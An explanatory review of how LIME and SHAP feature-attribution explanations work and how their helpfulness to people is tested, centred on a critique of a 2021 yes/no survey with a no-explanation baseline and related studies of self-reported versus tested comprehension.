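# Testing whether LIME and SHAP explanations help people understand a model: yes/no surveys with a no-explanation baseline

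## What are LIME and SHAP explanations, and how are they tested on people?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. It exists because many successful models, such as neural networks or votes among a thousand decision trees, are black boxes. People can see the input and the output, but the calculation in between has too many steps to follow as a chain of reasons. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in 2016, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), introduced in 2017, both explain such models one output at a time.

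LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction by giving each input feature (each item of information the model reads) a number for how much it pushed that prediction up or down. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution. For example, if a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 0.8 probability of default, the explanation might list high debts as raising that probability by 0.4 and a missed payment as raising it by 0.2. These numbers apply only to this applicant, and the same debts may count for less in another file. They also describe how the model behaves, so if it has learned something unreasonable about loans, an accurate attribution will look unreasonable too. People often want attributions so that they can find such problems.

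Feature attribution is still the usual choice in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. About 71% reported using feature attribution, more than any other class of method, though they named 16 techniques within it.

### How LIME works

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) based LIME on the idea that a model can be complicated overall and still behave simply near one input. LIME first divides the input into parts, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes thousands of altered versions by deleting random sets of words or greying out random sets of patches. It runs the original model on each version, records the output, and gives more weight to versions closer to the original input. Finally, it fits a simple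 model to the weighted results, usually a sum with one coefficient per part, and these coefficients serve as the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the black box, *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, and π<sub>x</sub> is the weight for closeness to *x*. The term *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*. For the additive version it is a weighted sum of squared errors over the samples *z*, where *z′* is the on/off form of *z*:

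$$L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. In the text version it sets a hard limit, since any *g* that uses more than *K* words gets an infinite penalty. The formula therefore trades fidelity against readability, and someone has to choose *K*, the width of the neighbourhood and the switches. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the method cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why.

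LIME needs an extra step for tables of numbers, because an income or a body weight has no natural "off" position. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of the method, LIME by default cuts each numerical feature into four bins at its quartiles. It then creates new samples by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from it. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains that the simple model is fitted to a 1 or a 0 in place of each value: 1 if the value falls into the same bin as the original input, and 0 otherwise. A coefficient therefore compares the feature's current bin with its other bins, though a newcomer might well misread it as the effect of a small increase in the value.

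### How SHAP works

SHAP is based on cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how several players who earn a sum together should divide it when their contributions depend on who else is playing. His answer was to have the players join one at a time and give each player the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order. This average is called the player's Shapley value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the prediction as the sum to divide.

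The loan example shows the calculation. Let feature A be the high debts and B the missed payment, and suppose the model's output depends on which of them it knows about:

| Features known | Model output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.8 |

If A is added first, it raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If it is added second, it raises the output from 0.3 to 0.8, a gain of 0.5. A's attribution is the average, 0.4. For B the two gains are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. The starting value and the two attributions add up exactly to the prediction: 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. Each feature raises the output more when the other is already present. Averaging splits this joint effect evenly between them, so the chart doesn't show that it exists.

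With more features the same average takes the form

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over the subsets that leave out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output the model would be expected to give if it knew only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. The starting point, with nothing known, is the base value, in effect the model's average output.

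Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution method has three properties at once. The attributions sum to the prediction; a missing feature receives zero; and if a change to the model increases a feature's contribution or leaves it the same, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not decrease. People often cite this proof as SHAP's advantage over LIME, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness holds only after somebody has fixed *v*, the rule for what the model does without a feature. Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so the software has to fill the gap, for example by averaging over other people's values. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained a cancer-risk calculator by filling each gap with the value for a healthy,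 non-smoking 40-year-old of the patient's sex. With a different reference person, the same patient would get different SHAP values from the same model.

The number of terms in the sum also grows quickly. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so in practice the software estimates the sum. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's weighted fit with different weights, which change the attributions in the loan example. Suppose LIME samples all four combinations equally often and halves a sample's weight for each feature switched off. The best additive fit then gives A about 0.43 and B about 0.23, and it predicts 0.78 for the applicant, while the model's output was 0.8. Kernel SHAP puts infinite weight on the two extremes, everything off and everything on. This forces the fit to match the model's outputs there, 0.2 and 0.8, and gives A 0.4 and B 0.2.

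### What a participant sees

In this report, a case is one input with the model's output, shown to a participant with or without an explanation. In most studies, the explanation is a small chart beside the output, and participants rarely see how it was computed.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (Saluja, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known yes/no survey of the two methods. It used a model that forecast a consultancy's monthly sales deals. The LIME chart was a stack of horizontal bars, green for features that raised the forecast and red for features that lowered it, with longer bars for larger effects. Beside each feature's name was a range, because LIME sorts feature values into bins. In the chart for December 2018, the longest bar was red and stood for the hours sales staff had spent in meetings, with a value below 0.68. The company's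 figures were confidential, so participants saw every value rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and were not told how many hours 0.68 represented. The SHAP chart for the same month marked each effect with a dot and gave no ranges. The two charts agreed on three of their five features. LIME showed two of its five lowering the forecast, while SHAP showed all five raising it.

Colour conventions also vary. In SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a standard chart in the software, the bars start from the expected output and lead step by step to the prediction. Red bars raise the output and blue bars lower it. A participant who has learned from a LIME chart that red means "lowers" would read the colours backwards.

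Nearly all such charts also show only some of the features. Saluja and colleagues showed the top five and Rago and colleagues the top six. Leaving features out is reasonable because, as Ribeiro and colleagues observed, nobody can take in hundreds of weights, even if each one is available for inspection. But SHAP guarantees that the values add up to the prediction only when all the features are included, so the numbers on a shortened chart no longer do. The waterfall plot avoids this by combining the remaining features into one last bar. It shows ten rows by default, according to SHAP's documentation.

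A chart of this kind justifies only one output. In their review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, which covers evaluations with human participants, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found that most studies justified single outputs and left participants to explain the rest to themselves. Presumably people who see enough single cases begin to understand how the model works in general, but studies need to test whether they do.

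### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a scheme that sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and most researchers who plan such a study start from it.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing a real task. For example, doctors use the explanations while diagnosing patients, and the researcher counts errors found or diagnoses improved. This gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants (people without training in machine learning or in the field where the model is used) can do it. It costs less and allows larger samples, but the task is less like the real use. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, so the researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as how few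 features an explanation uses.

The original LIME paper contains examples from the lower two levels. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used at most ten features for any input, so that they knew the correct list, and LIME recovered more than 90% of it. In another, they showed workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, explanations from two text classifiers and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. The first test measures only fidelity, and an explanation can name all the right features and still confuse people. For this reason, Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests without people were most appropriate for kinds of explanation that had already passed tests with people. The field has not kept to that order, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes evaluation without people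 as the currently dominant approach.

Yes/no surveys belong to the human-grounded level. For this level, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested asking people to choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (a simulation task), or say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. Their suggestions do not include asking people whether they have understood.

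### Reported and tested comprehension

Reported comprehension is what participants say about their own understanding, for example by answering "yes, I understood". Tested comprehension is how well they answer questions that have a right answer. A study can measure either or both, and what participants report can differ from how well they do on the test.

Rago and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how well they thought they had understood each explanation, and then to choose which of four descriptions correctly stated what a percentage in the chart meant. Members of the public gave SHAP charts an average of 5.6 and medical students gave them 6.2, but the researchers could not distinguish either group's choices of description from guessing. The test may have been too hard, as they acknowledge, because the correct description of a SHAP value is complicated.

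Reviews of the field do not always separate self-reported understanding from understanding measured by task performance. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) sorted 97 user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of person and machine, but the label "understanding" does not make clear which kind is meant. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) is more useful here because it groups self-reported understanding with self-reported trust and lists task performance separately.

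Some studies with human participants measure neither kind of comprehension. For example, Lundberg and Lee described simple scoring rules to online workers and asked them to divide the credit for a result. Under one rule, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 with both. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1. The workers' answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or a third method. This is evidence that SHAP divides credit as people would when they already understand the model. The experiment did not test whether a SHAP chart helps people who do not understand the model.

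### Who sees which condition

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers usually compare it with a no-explanation condition, in which participants see cases without any explanation. Some papers label this condition noXAI or noEXP. Researchers can assign people to it in two ways.

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. Saluja and colleagues used this design, showing LIME explanations to 20 people, SHAP explanations to another 20 and no explanation to a third group of 20. Each person judged ten cases, but the survey is still between-subjects because nobody answered both with and without an explanation.

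In a within-subject design, each participant sees every condition being compared. Ribeiro and colleagues used this design with a deliberately bad classifier, which they had trained on photographs where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions without explanations and asked them questions, then showed the same ten with explanations and asked again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the pictures twice.

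An experiment can also include both within-subject and between-subjects comparisons. In Rago and colleagues' experiment, every participant saw SHAP charts and explanations from a simpler method, so the comparison between the two methods was within-subject. Half of the participants saw the simpler method's explanations as charts and the other half saw them as text, so the comparison between those formats was between-subjects.

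### How rarely anyone checks

Studies of any of these kinds are scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation by people. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included a study with human participants.

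The figure is probably too low. The published search terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", so the search would have missed a paper that used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 11% included user studies. The language model's answers matched those of human readers in 88% of a sample of 25, so this number is rough as well. The two counts differ by a factor of about fifteen, probably largely because one searched abstracts across a whole literature and the other examined papers from a few selective venues. On either count, about nine in ten papers or more report no tests on people.

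Suh and colleagues found that in many of the 128 papers, the evaluation with people amounted to a question of the form "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many participants they had.

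## What did the 2021 yes/no survey do and find?

Saluja and colleagues asked a yes/no question similar to one that Suh and colleagues found in many papers, but they repeated it over ten cases and added a no-explanation condition. The survey came from Saluja's master's project at a digital consultancy. *Interpreting Multivariate Time Series for an Organization Health Platform* (Saluja, 2021) includes the full questionnaire and quotations from many of the participants' comments.

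### The forecasting model

The consultancy wanted to know how its sales work affected the number of deals it closed each month. Saluja interviewed sales staff and executives, then used ten years of company records to build five monthly measures. Three counted meetings: those that sales staff attended, those they held with the company's fifty biggest clients, and internal ones about those clients. The fourth counted face-to-face meetings with clients, which Saluja inferred from company credit card spending. The fifth counted the hours sales staff spent in meetings.

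The model was a support vector regression, a standard method that can fit curved relationships between inputs and output. Its twenty inputs for each month were the five measures for that month and for each of the three months before, so it forecast December's deals partly from December's own meetings. On months that Saluja had kept out of the training data, the forecasts differed from the true number of deals by 9.29% on average. The ten cases came from these months.

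### Why participants did not predict the output

Saluja first considered a simulation task, in which participants guess a model's output. In two earlier studies, participants had read a film review and an explanation, then guessed whether a model had labelled the review positive or negative. Saluja thought it "very unreasonable" to ask people to guess a sales forecast this way, because the output could be any of infinitely many numbers.

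Researchers can still ask people to guess a numerical output, because they can score each guess by its distance from the model's output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had already asked 998 online workers to estimate the prices a model would predict for New York apartments. Those who saw a model with only two features and visible coefficients came closest. Unlike Saluja's participants, these workers saw real floor areas and prices and practised on ten apartments first. Someone looking at rescaled sales figures for an unfamiliar company would have had little basis for a guess, so the presentation may have been a bigger obstacle than the numerical output.

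Later researchers have used prediction tasks with time series. *XForecast* (2024) proposed measures that score explanations of forecasting models by how well they help people predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues included a prediction task when they tested explanations on site with 14 control room operators. These operators were domain experts, and Saluja had left testing with such experts to future work for lack of time and resources.

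Saluja adapted a loan experiment by three co-authors of the 2021 paper, rather than using a simulation task. In *Explainable Agents for Less Bias in Human-Agent Decision Making*, Malhi, Knapic and Främling (2020) gave 65 people fifteen loan applications each, with a model's recommendation to approve or reject each application. One group saw LIME explanations, another saw SHAP explanations and a third saw none. The researchers had trained the model on invented data that was biased against women, which affected four of the fifteen recommendations. Participants did well if they overrode those four and followed the other eleven.

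According to the slides from Malhi and colleagues' talk, people overrode the biased recommendations 48 out of 80 times without explanations (60%), 63 out of 100 times with LIME (63%) and 57 out of 80 times with SHAP (71%). None of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

Saluja kept the loan experiment's three groups and much of its questionnaire but replaced the decision to approve or reject with a question about understanding. The sales survey therefore measured only whether people said they understood, and answers to its main question couldn't be marked right or wrong as the loan decisions could.

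### What participants saw

Each of the three groups of 20 received a link to its own web application, which opened with a description of the forecasting problem and instructions. Everyone then saw the ten cases in the same order. This kept the groups comparable, but any practice or tiredness would have affected the same late cases in every group.

For a case such as December 2018, the LIME application showed a table of the model's inputs, the number of deals the model forecast, and the chart of green and red bars. At the end, participants answered yes or no to whether "the explanation helped them in understanding the prediction in a more understandable way". The SHAP application had the same table, forecast and question, but its chart used dots instead of bars.

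The no-explanation application showed only the table and the forecast. Because these participants had no explanation to be asked about, Saluja asked them whether "they were able to understand the prediction", which is a different question from the one asked of participants who saw explanations.

The researchers answered questions about the cases by phone or text message but would not explain the charts. After the tenth case, all participants gave their age, gender and education and rated their experience of the application from 0 to 5. The two explanation groups also rated their satisfaction with the explanations on the same scale and said whether the explanations were good enough for them to trust the predictions.

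### What they answered

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers out of 200 | 86 | 82 | 7 |
| Mean "yes" answers per person, out of 10 | 4.30 | 4.10 | 0.35 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 3.50 | 3.97 | 1.14 |
| Mean satisfaction with explanations (0–5) | 2.95 | 2.6 | – |
| Explanations good enough to trust predictions | 55% | 31.6% | – |
| Mean rating of user experience (0–5) | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.95 |

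Saluja and colleagues had three hypotheses: that people would say yes more often with LIME than without an explanation, more often with SHAP than without one, and more often with LIME than with SHAP. They counted each person's yes answers and compared the groups two at a time with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the amount of chance variation to expect in that difference. For LIME against no explanation, the calculation is

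$$t = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{S_A^2/n_A + S_B^2/n_B}} = \frac{4.30 - 0.35}{\sqrt{12.221/20 + 1.292/20}} \approx 4.8$$

where *m* is a group's average, *S*² its variance and *n* its number of participants. The p-value was 0.00008. In other words, if the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 8 of every 100,000 such surveys. For SHAP against no explanation, *t* was about 4.1 and the p-value was 0.001. (One of the paper's tables gives the variance of the no-explanation group as 0.867 instead of 1.292. This is probably a copying slip, since 0.867 is also the p-value for LIME against SHAP.)

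The survey did not support the third hypothesis. LIME received four more yes answers than SHAP out of 200, and a gap at least that large would appear in about 87% of surveys even if the two groups did not differ. Saluja nevertheless wrote that the result supported the hypothesis "to a little extent", and noted that the satisfaction, trust and experience ratings also favoured LIME. These ratings add little evidence. The satisfaction averages differ by 0.35 on a six-point scale, which could easily be chance with 20 people per group and standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.46. The ratings also came from the same 40 people, so a few easily pleased participants in the LIME group could have raised every measure.

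Saluja and colleagues concluded from the first two comparisons that LIME and SHAP explanations "greatly helped" lay people understand the predictions. But the LIME group said no in 114 of 200 answers (57%) and the SHAP group in 118 (59%), so by the participants' own account, the explanations did not help in most cases. The gap between these groups and the no-explanation group is large because the no-explanation group rarely said yes. The answers better support the claim that the explanations helped in a large minority of cases.

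People in the same group also answered very differently, which the averages don't show. With a standard deviation of almost 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, many SHAP participants must have said yes to nearly every case or to hardly any. In the no-explanation group, the published mean and variance fit only one pattern for the seven yes answers, in which one person said yes five times, two said it once each, and the other 17 never did.

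### Trust and user experience

Eleven of the 20 LIME participants said that the explanations were good enough for them to trust the predictions. For SHAP, the paper gives 31.6%, which matches 6 of 19 people, and the thesis gives 40%, which matches 8 of 20. Dropping one participant would not account for the difference. By either figure, most of the SHAP group did not find the explanations good enough.

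Saluja also asked the no-explanation group whether explanations would make the predictions more trustworthy, and 95% said yes, which Saluja took as clear confirmation that predictions need explanations. But these participants had not seen any explanations and were presumably imagining good ones. Participants who saw real LIME and SHAP charts were much less impressed.

The no-explanation group almost never understood a prediction, yet it gave the highest rating for user experience. Saluja suggested that leaving out the charts had made the application simpler, which seems likely. A high rating for user experience is therefore weak evidence that people understood the predictions.

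### Who took part

Saluja made sure that each application had its own 20 people but did not otherwise specifically control who took part, and reports no random assignment. Of the 60 participants, 55 had at least a bachelor's degree, and 44 had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They counted as lay participants because they did not work in the company's sales teams or need to know about explainable machine learning, but most had probably read many charts before. People with less schooling might have found the explanations harder to understand.

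The groups also differed in age and background. Half of the no-explanation group were over 30, compared with three people in the LIME group and two in the SHAP group. Twelve people in the no-explanation group had a technical or scientific background, compared with 17 in the LIME group and 15 in the SHAP group.

These differences could matter, because in the LIME group younger people, men and people with a technical or scientific background said yes more often, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.50 in size. This is weak evidence, though, because Saluja tested 14 correlations across the three groups, and only three LIME participants lacked such a background. In the SHAP group, the correlation with background was in the opposite direction but not statistically significant.

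The differences in age and background are unlikely to explain the main result. Only three people in the no-explanation group ever said yes. Even if all three had technical or scientific backgrounds, the other nine people in the group with such backgrounds never said yes. The difference in question wording is a more serious problem for the comparison.

### What participants complained about

Many of the comments concerned the numbers. Saluja had rescaled every input with the formula

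$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

so that a measure's lowest month became 0 and its highest became 1. Besides hiding the company's figures, this stopped inputs with large values from dominating the model. A value of 0.68 for hours in meetings therefore lies 68% of the way from the lowest month to the highest, and participants knew neither end of that scale.

Participants in both explanation groups found the decimals confusing and asked for the original values. The forecast was shown as a plain count of deals, and two people in the SHAP group wanted it rescaled too, for consistency. A LIME participant said there was no "frame of reference to judge the predictions" and suggested giving the average number of sales per month. Without that average, a reader can't tell whether a forecast is high or low, and so can't tell what the chart is supposed to explain.

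The charts were also harder to read because the same activity could appear more than once, each time with a code for how many months earlier it had taken place. In the LIME chart for December 2018, for example, internal meetings about top clients appeared once for November and once for October. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) states that people need statistical expertise to read the output of explanation methods, especially for time series.

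Some LIME participants did not understand the bars. One wrote, "I did not get the point of this". Others asked for a legend, clearer axes and worked examples. One participant understood the chart well enough to object to it, and asked why more meetings in the previous month would lower the forecast. Saluja had noticed the same problem in the December chart, where a high number of meetings with top clients lowered the forecast, and thought that experts might be able to make sense of it. The model may also have learned a pattern that made no business sense. In that case the chart would have shown the model's behaviour correctly, but a participant who said it did not help would still have counted against LIME.

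The ranges printed beside the LIME bars may have added to the confusion. A range is only the bin LIME put the value in, and it doesn't explain why a low value should reduce sales. But Saluja described the ranges as the reasoning behind each effect, so that hours in meetings lowered the forecast "because" their value was below 0.68.

SHAP participants objected mainly to the dots. They asked for bars or lines, colours to separate positive from negative effects, and a label on the horizontal axis. One said that because the meaning of a dot was unclear, the natural reaction was to look on the chart for the numbers from the input table. Those numbers aren't there, because the chart shows each input's effect on the forecast, not its size.

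Other participants formed a theory of what a SHAP value was. One thought it might be like a regression coefficient, and another took it for a correlation with the output. Saluja quoted both as signs that participants had understood SHAP values correctly. Both had grasped that the values relate to influence on the output, but their theories were wrong. A coefficient gives the change in the output for each unit increase in an input, and a correlation describes a pattern across many cases, whereas a SHAP value is one input's share of a single forecast. Someone with either theory could still have answered "yes, the explanation helped".

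The dots came from a chart that SHAP's developers had designed for a different purpose. According to SHAP's documentation, the *beeswarm plot* summarises how the top features affect the output across a whole dataset, with one dot per instance in each row. With hundreds of instances, the dots form a visible spread. Saluja used this kind of summary plot for one month at a time, so each row had only one dot.

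The survey therefore compared LIME values drawn as coloured bars with SHAP values drawn as isolated dots. If SHAP's numbers were easier to understand but its chart was harder to read, the two effects could have cancelled out to give the near tie between 86 and 82. To separate them, a researcher would have to draw both sets of values in the same kind of chart.

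## What does a "yes" show, and what should it be compared with?

The 86 yes answers from the LIME group in the 2021 survey are people's own reports of their understanding. To infer what they understood, a researcher has to rule out other reasons for saying yes. How well the researcher can do this depends mostly on the wording of the question and on the comparison condition.

### Reasons for saying yes

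After seeing the LIME chart for December 2018, with its long red bar for hours spent in meetings, one participant might say yes because they can now name the inputs that raised the forecast and the ones that lowered it. Another might say yes after working out only what the colours and lengths of the bars mean. The second participant understands the explanation but may not understand the forecast, because the chart showed only five of the model's twenty inputs.

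People also say yes because a reason sounds right. Most people already believe that more client meetings bring more sales, so a chart that matches this belief feels clear even if they haven't followed it. The participant who asked why more meetings would lower the forecast may have read the chart more carefully than some who said yes.

Some recent studies separately measure judgments that a single yes/no question would mix together. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants judged explanations that showed how a change to the input would have changed the output. They said whether each explanation was understandable and, separately, whether it was plausible, and they could answer "I don't know". In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judging loan applications rated how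 well they understood the loan's attributes, the AI's information and the explanation. The type of assistance they received made no detectable difference to their ratings for the loan's attributes, but it did affect their ratings for the AI's information and the explanation.

People may also say yes for reasons that have little to do with what the chart shows. One is response bias, a tendency to say yes (or no) whatever the case shows, which often comes from politeness. Saluja and colleagues recruited people from their university environment, so some participants may not have wanted to disappoint them. Participants also know they are in an experiment, and Ting and Montgomery (2023) point out in *Taming human subjects* that they may react to attempts to manipulate their behaviour and attitudes. Anyone who is asked after each of ten charts whether it helped can guess which answer the researchers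 hope for. Expectations can matter too. In the experiments reported in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), high expectations of an AI system were enough to change how participants perceived it.

A general habit of agreeing can't explain the 2021 result, because people in the no-explanation group presumably would have had it too, and they said yes only 7 times in 200. But only people who received an explanation could be polite about it, so that kind of politeness would have raised only the LIME and SHAP counts.

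### Two different questions

The question wording could also have affected the gap, because people with charts were asked whether the explanation had helped, while people without charts were asked whether they understood the forecast. Someone who understood nothing before seeing the chart and a little afterwards could truthfully say that it helped, but would still say no if asked whether they understood the forecast. Someone who found the forecast obvious from the table would say that they understood it but that the chart hadn't helped. The gap between 7 and 86 therefore mixes the effect of the chart with the effect of the wording, and no later analysis can separate them.

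A small experiment gives some idea of how much the wording can matter. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 30 people with an IT background to plan meals using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones that told them nothing new. All 30 responded to both of these statements:

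| Number who agreed, out of 10 | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel I have understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| The app's explanations made the algorithm more understandable to me | 1 | 8 | 9 |

In the real-explanation group, nine people said that the explanations had helped, but only six felt that they had understood (both statements are paraphrased). These numbers are tiny, but the difference makes sense, because it is easier to agree that something helped than to claim that you understood. If the LIME and SHAP groups had answered the question that Saluja and colleagues asked the no-explanation group, they would probably have said yes fewer than 86 and 82 times, respectively.

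Asking every group whether the explanation helped would not solve the problem, because the no-explanation group has no explanation to judge. In the nutrition app study, nine of the ten people in that group disagreed that the explanations had helped, but only three disagreed that they had understood.

A better survey would ask everyone the same question after each case, such as "Do you understand why the model gave this forecast?" The instructions could define a yes as, for example, being able to tell a colleague which inputs mattered most and whether each raised or lowered the forecast. The survey could then ask the groups with charts whether they understood the chart and whether it helped. Those answers would help compare LIME with SHAP, but not compare either with no explanation.

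The wording should also avoid hinting that something is missing. Saluja and colleagues asked the no-explanation group whether they could trust the predictions "without appropriate explanations". They asked this after the ten cases, so it can't have lowered the count of seven. But it may have encouraged people to say that explanations would make the predictions more trustworthy, as 95% of them did.

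### The illusion of explanatory depth

Even a well-worded question measures only how well people think they understand, and they often overestimate this. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then to explain how these worked. People lowered their ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. A SHAP chart could easily encourage this, because it lists the features without showing how they interact.

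In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people using SHAP explanations. Forty people from a university mailing list did the study under supervision over video calls, and 107 online workers with degrees did a slightly longer version alone. Most participants in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

Participants played the part of a private lender. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, and it used seven features. The explanations coloured each cell of the table red if its value raised the estimated risk and blue if its value lowered it, with stronger colour for larger effects. Pointing at a cell showed the size of the effect. For one applicant, having three or more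 dependants lowered the estimated risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants could also load more requests or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

After each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. Chromik and colleagues told them that a 1 meant they could name the features the model used, a 4 meant they understood which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they understood how much each value mattered and how values might interact.

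| Stage just completed | Supervised (40 people), mean rating | Online (107 people), mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Studied predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Explored the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered eight questions about what the model would predict | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online workers 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86, so both groups had learned something, but they still got about two-thirds of the answers wrong. By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online workers rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations.

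Online workers in Chromik and colleagues' study rated their own understanding significantly higher after the second stage, when they had seen SHAP explanations. Three stages later, the same workers' average rating was lower than before they had seen any explanation. If the researchers had stopped after the second stage, they would have reported that SHAP explanations significantly increased understanding.

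Almost half of the supervised participants lowered their rating after trying to write down how the model worked, but the online workers' average rating barely changed until they saw their scores. The online workers had spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with the supervised group's 9.8, and Chromik and colleagues suspect that they were relying on quick impressions. This matters for yes/no surveys because people often complete them alone and never see a score.

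Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. One soon decided that credit history "correlates with the prediction without dependencies", then found an applicant who didn't fit that rule. Some assumed that a feature would always push the risk in the same direction, and called the AI's behaviour illogical when they found a case where it didn't. They were judging whether the model's reasons were plausible, which is different from understanding them.

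The experiment is limited evidence against yes/no surveys. Nobody went through all five stages without SHAP, so the explanations may not have caused the overconfidence. The online workers already rated themselves at 4.33 without explanations, and the rise to 4.75 may partly reflect extra time with the loans. The ratings were about how the model worked in general, whereas the 2021 question was about one forecast at a time. Somebody can understand why one applicant got a high risk score and still be unable to predict the next one. The results therefore show that people who feel they have understood SHAP explanations may do badly when tested, but not that the 86 yes answers were mistaken.

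The 2021 no-explanation group also looks unusual compared with the rating of 4.33. People who saw readable loan files without explanations thought they understood the model fairly well, while the 2021 group, who saw twenty rescaled decimals about an unfamiliar company, almost never thought they understood a forecast. Those decimals probably explain much of the low count of seven, and a survey with clearer inputs might find a much smaller gap.

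### Choosing a comparison condition

The review *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared explanations with a no-explanation condition. Researchers can instead use one of several other comparisons, each suited to a different question.

| What the comparison group sees | What a difference from the explanation group could reflect |
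|---|---|
| Input only | The prediction, the explanation or both |
| Input and prediction | Anything about the explanation, including its mere presence |
| Input, prediction and the model's confidence | Anything the explanation adds to a simple number |
| Input, prediction and an empty explanation | The information in the explanation |

People who see only the input can't say whether they understood the prediction, so this condition suits studies where participants make a decision. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, used it alongside four others. Participants judged whether short news items were true, then judged again after seeing one of five displays: no AI advice, a bare prediction, a prediction with SHAP values for the words, or one of two versions that revealed the SHAP values step by step. When the AI was wrong,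 participants ended up agreeing with it about 61% of the time with both the bare prediction and the ordinary SHAP display, so the SHAP values gave no clear protection against bad advice. Without the prediction-only condition, Yao could not have separated the effect of the SHAP values from the effect of the advice. However, each condition had few wrong predictions, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

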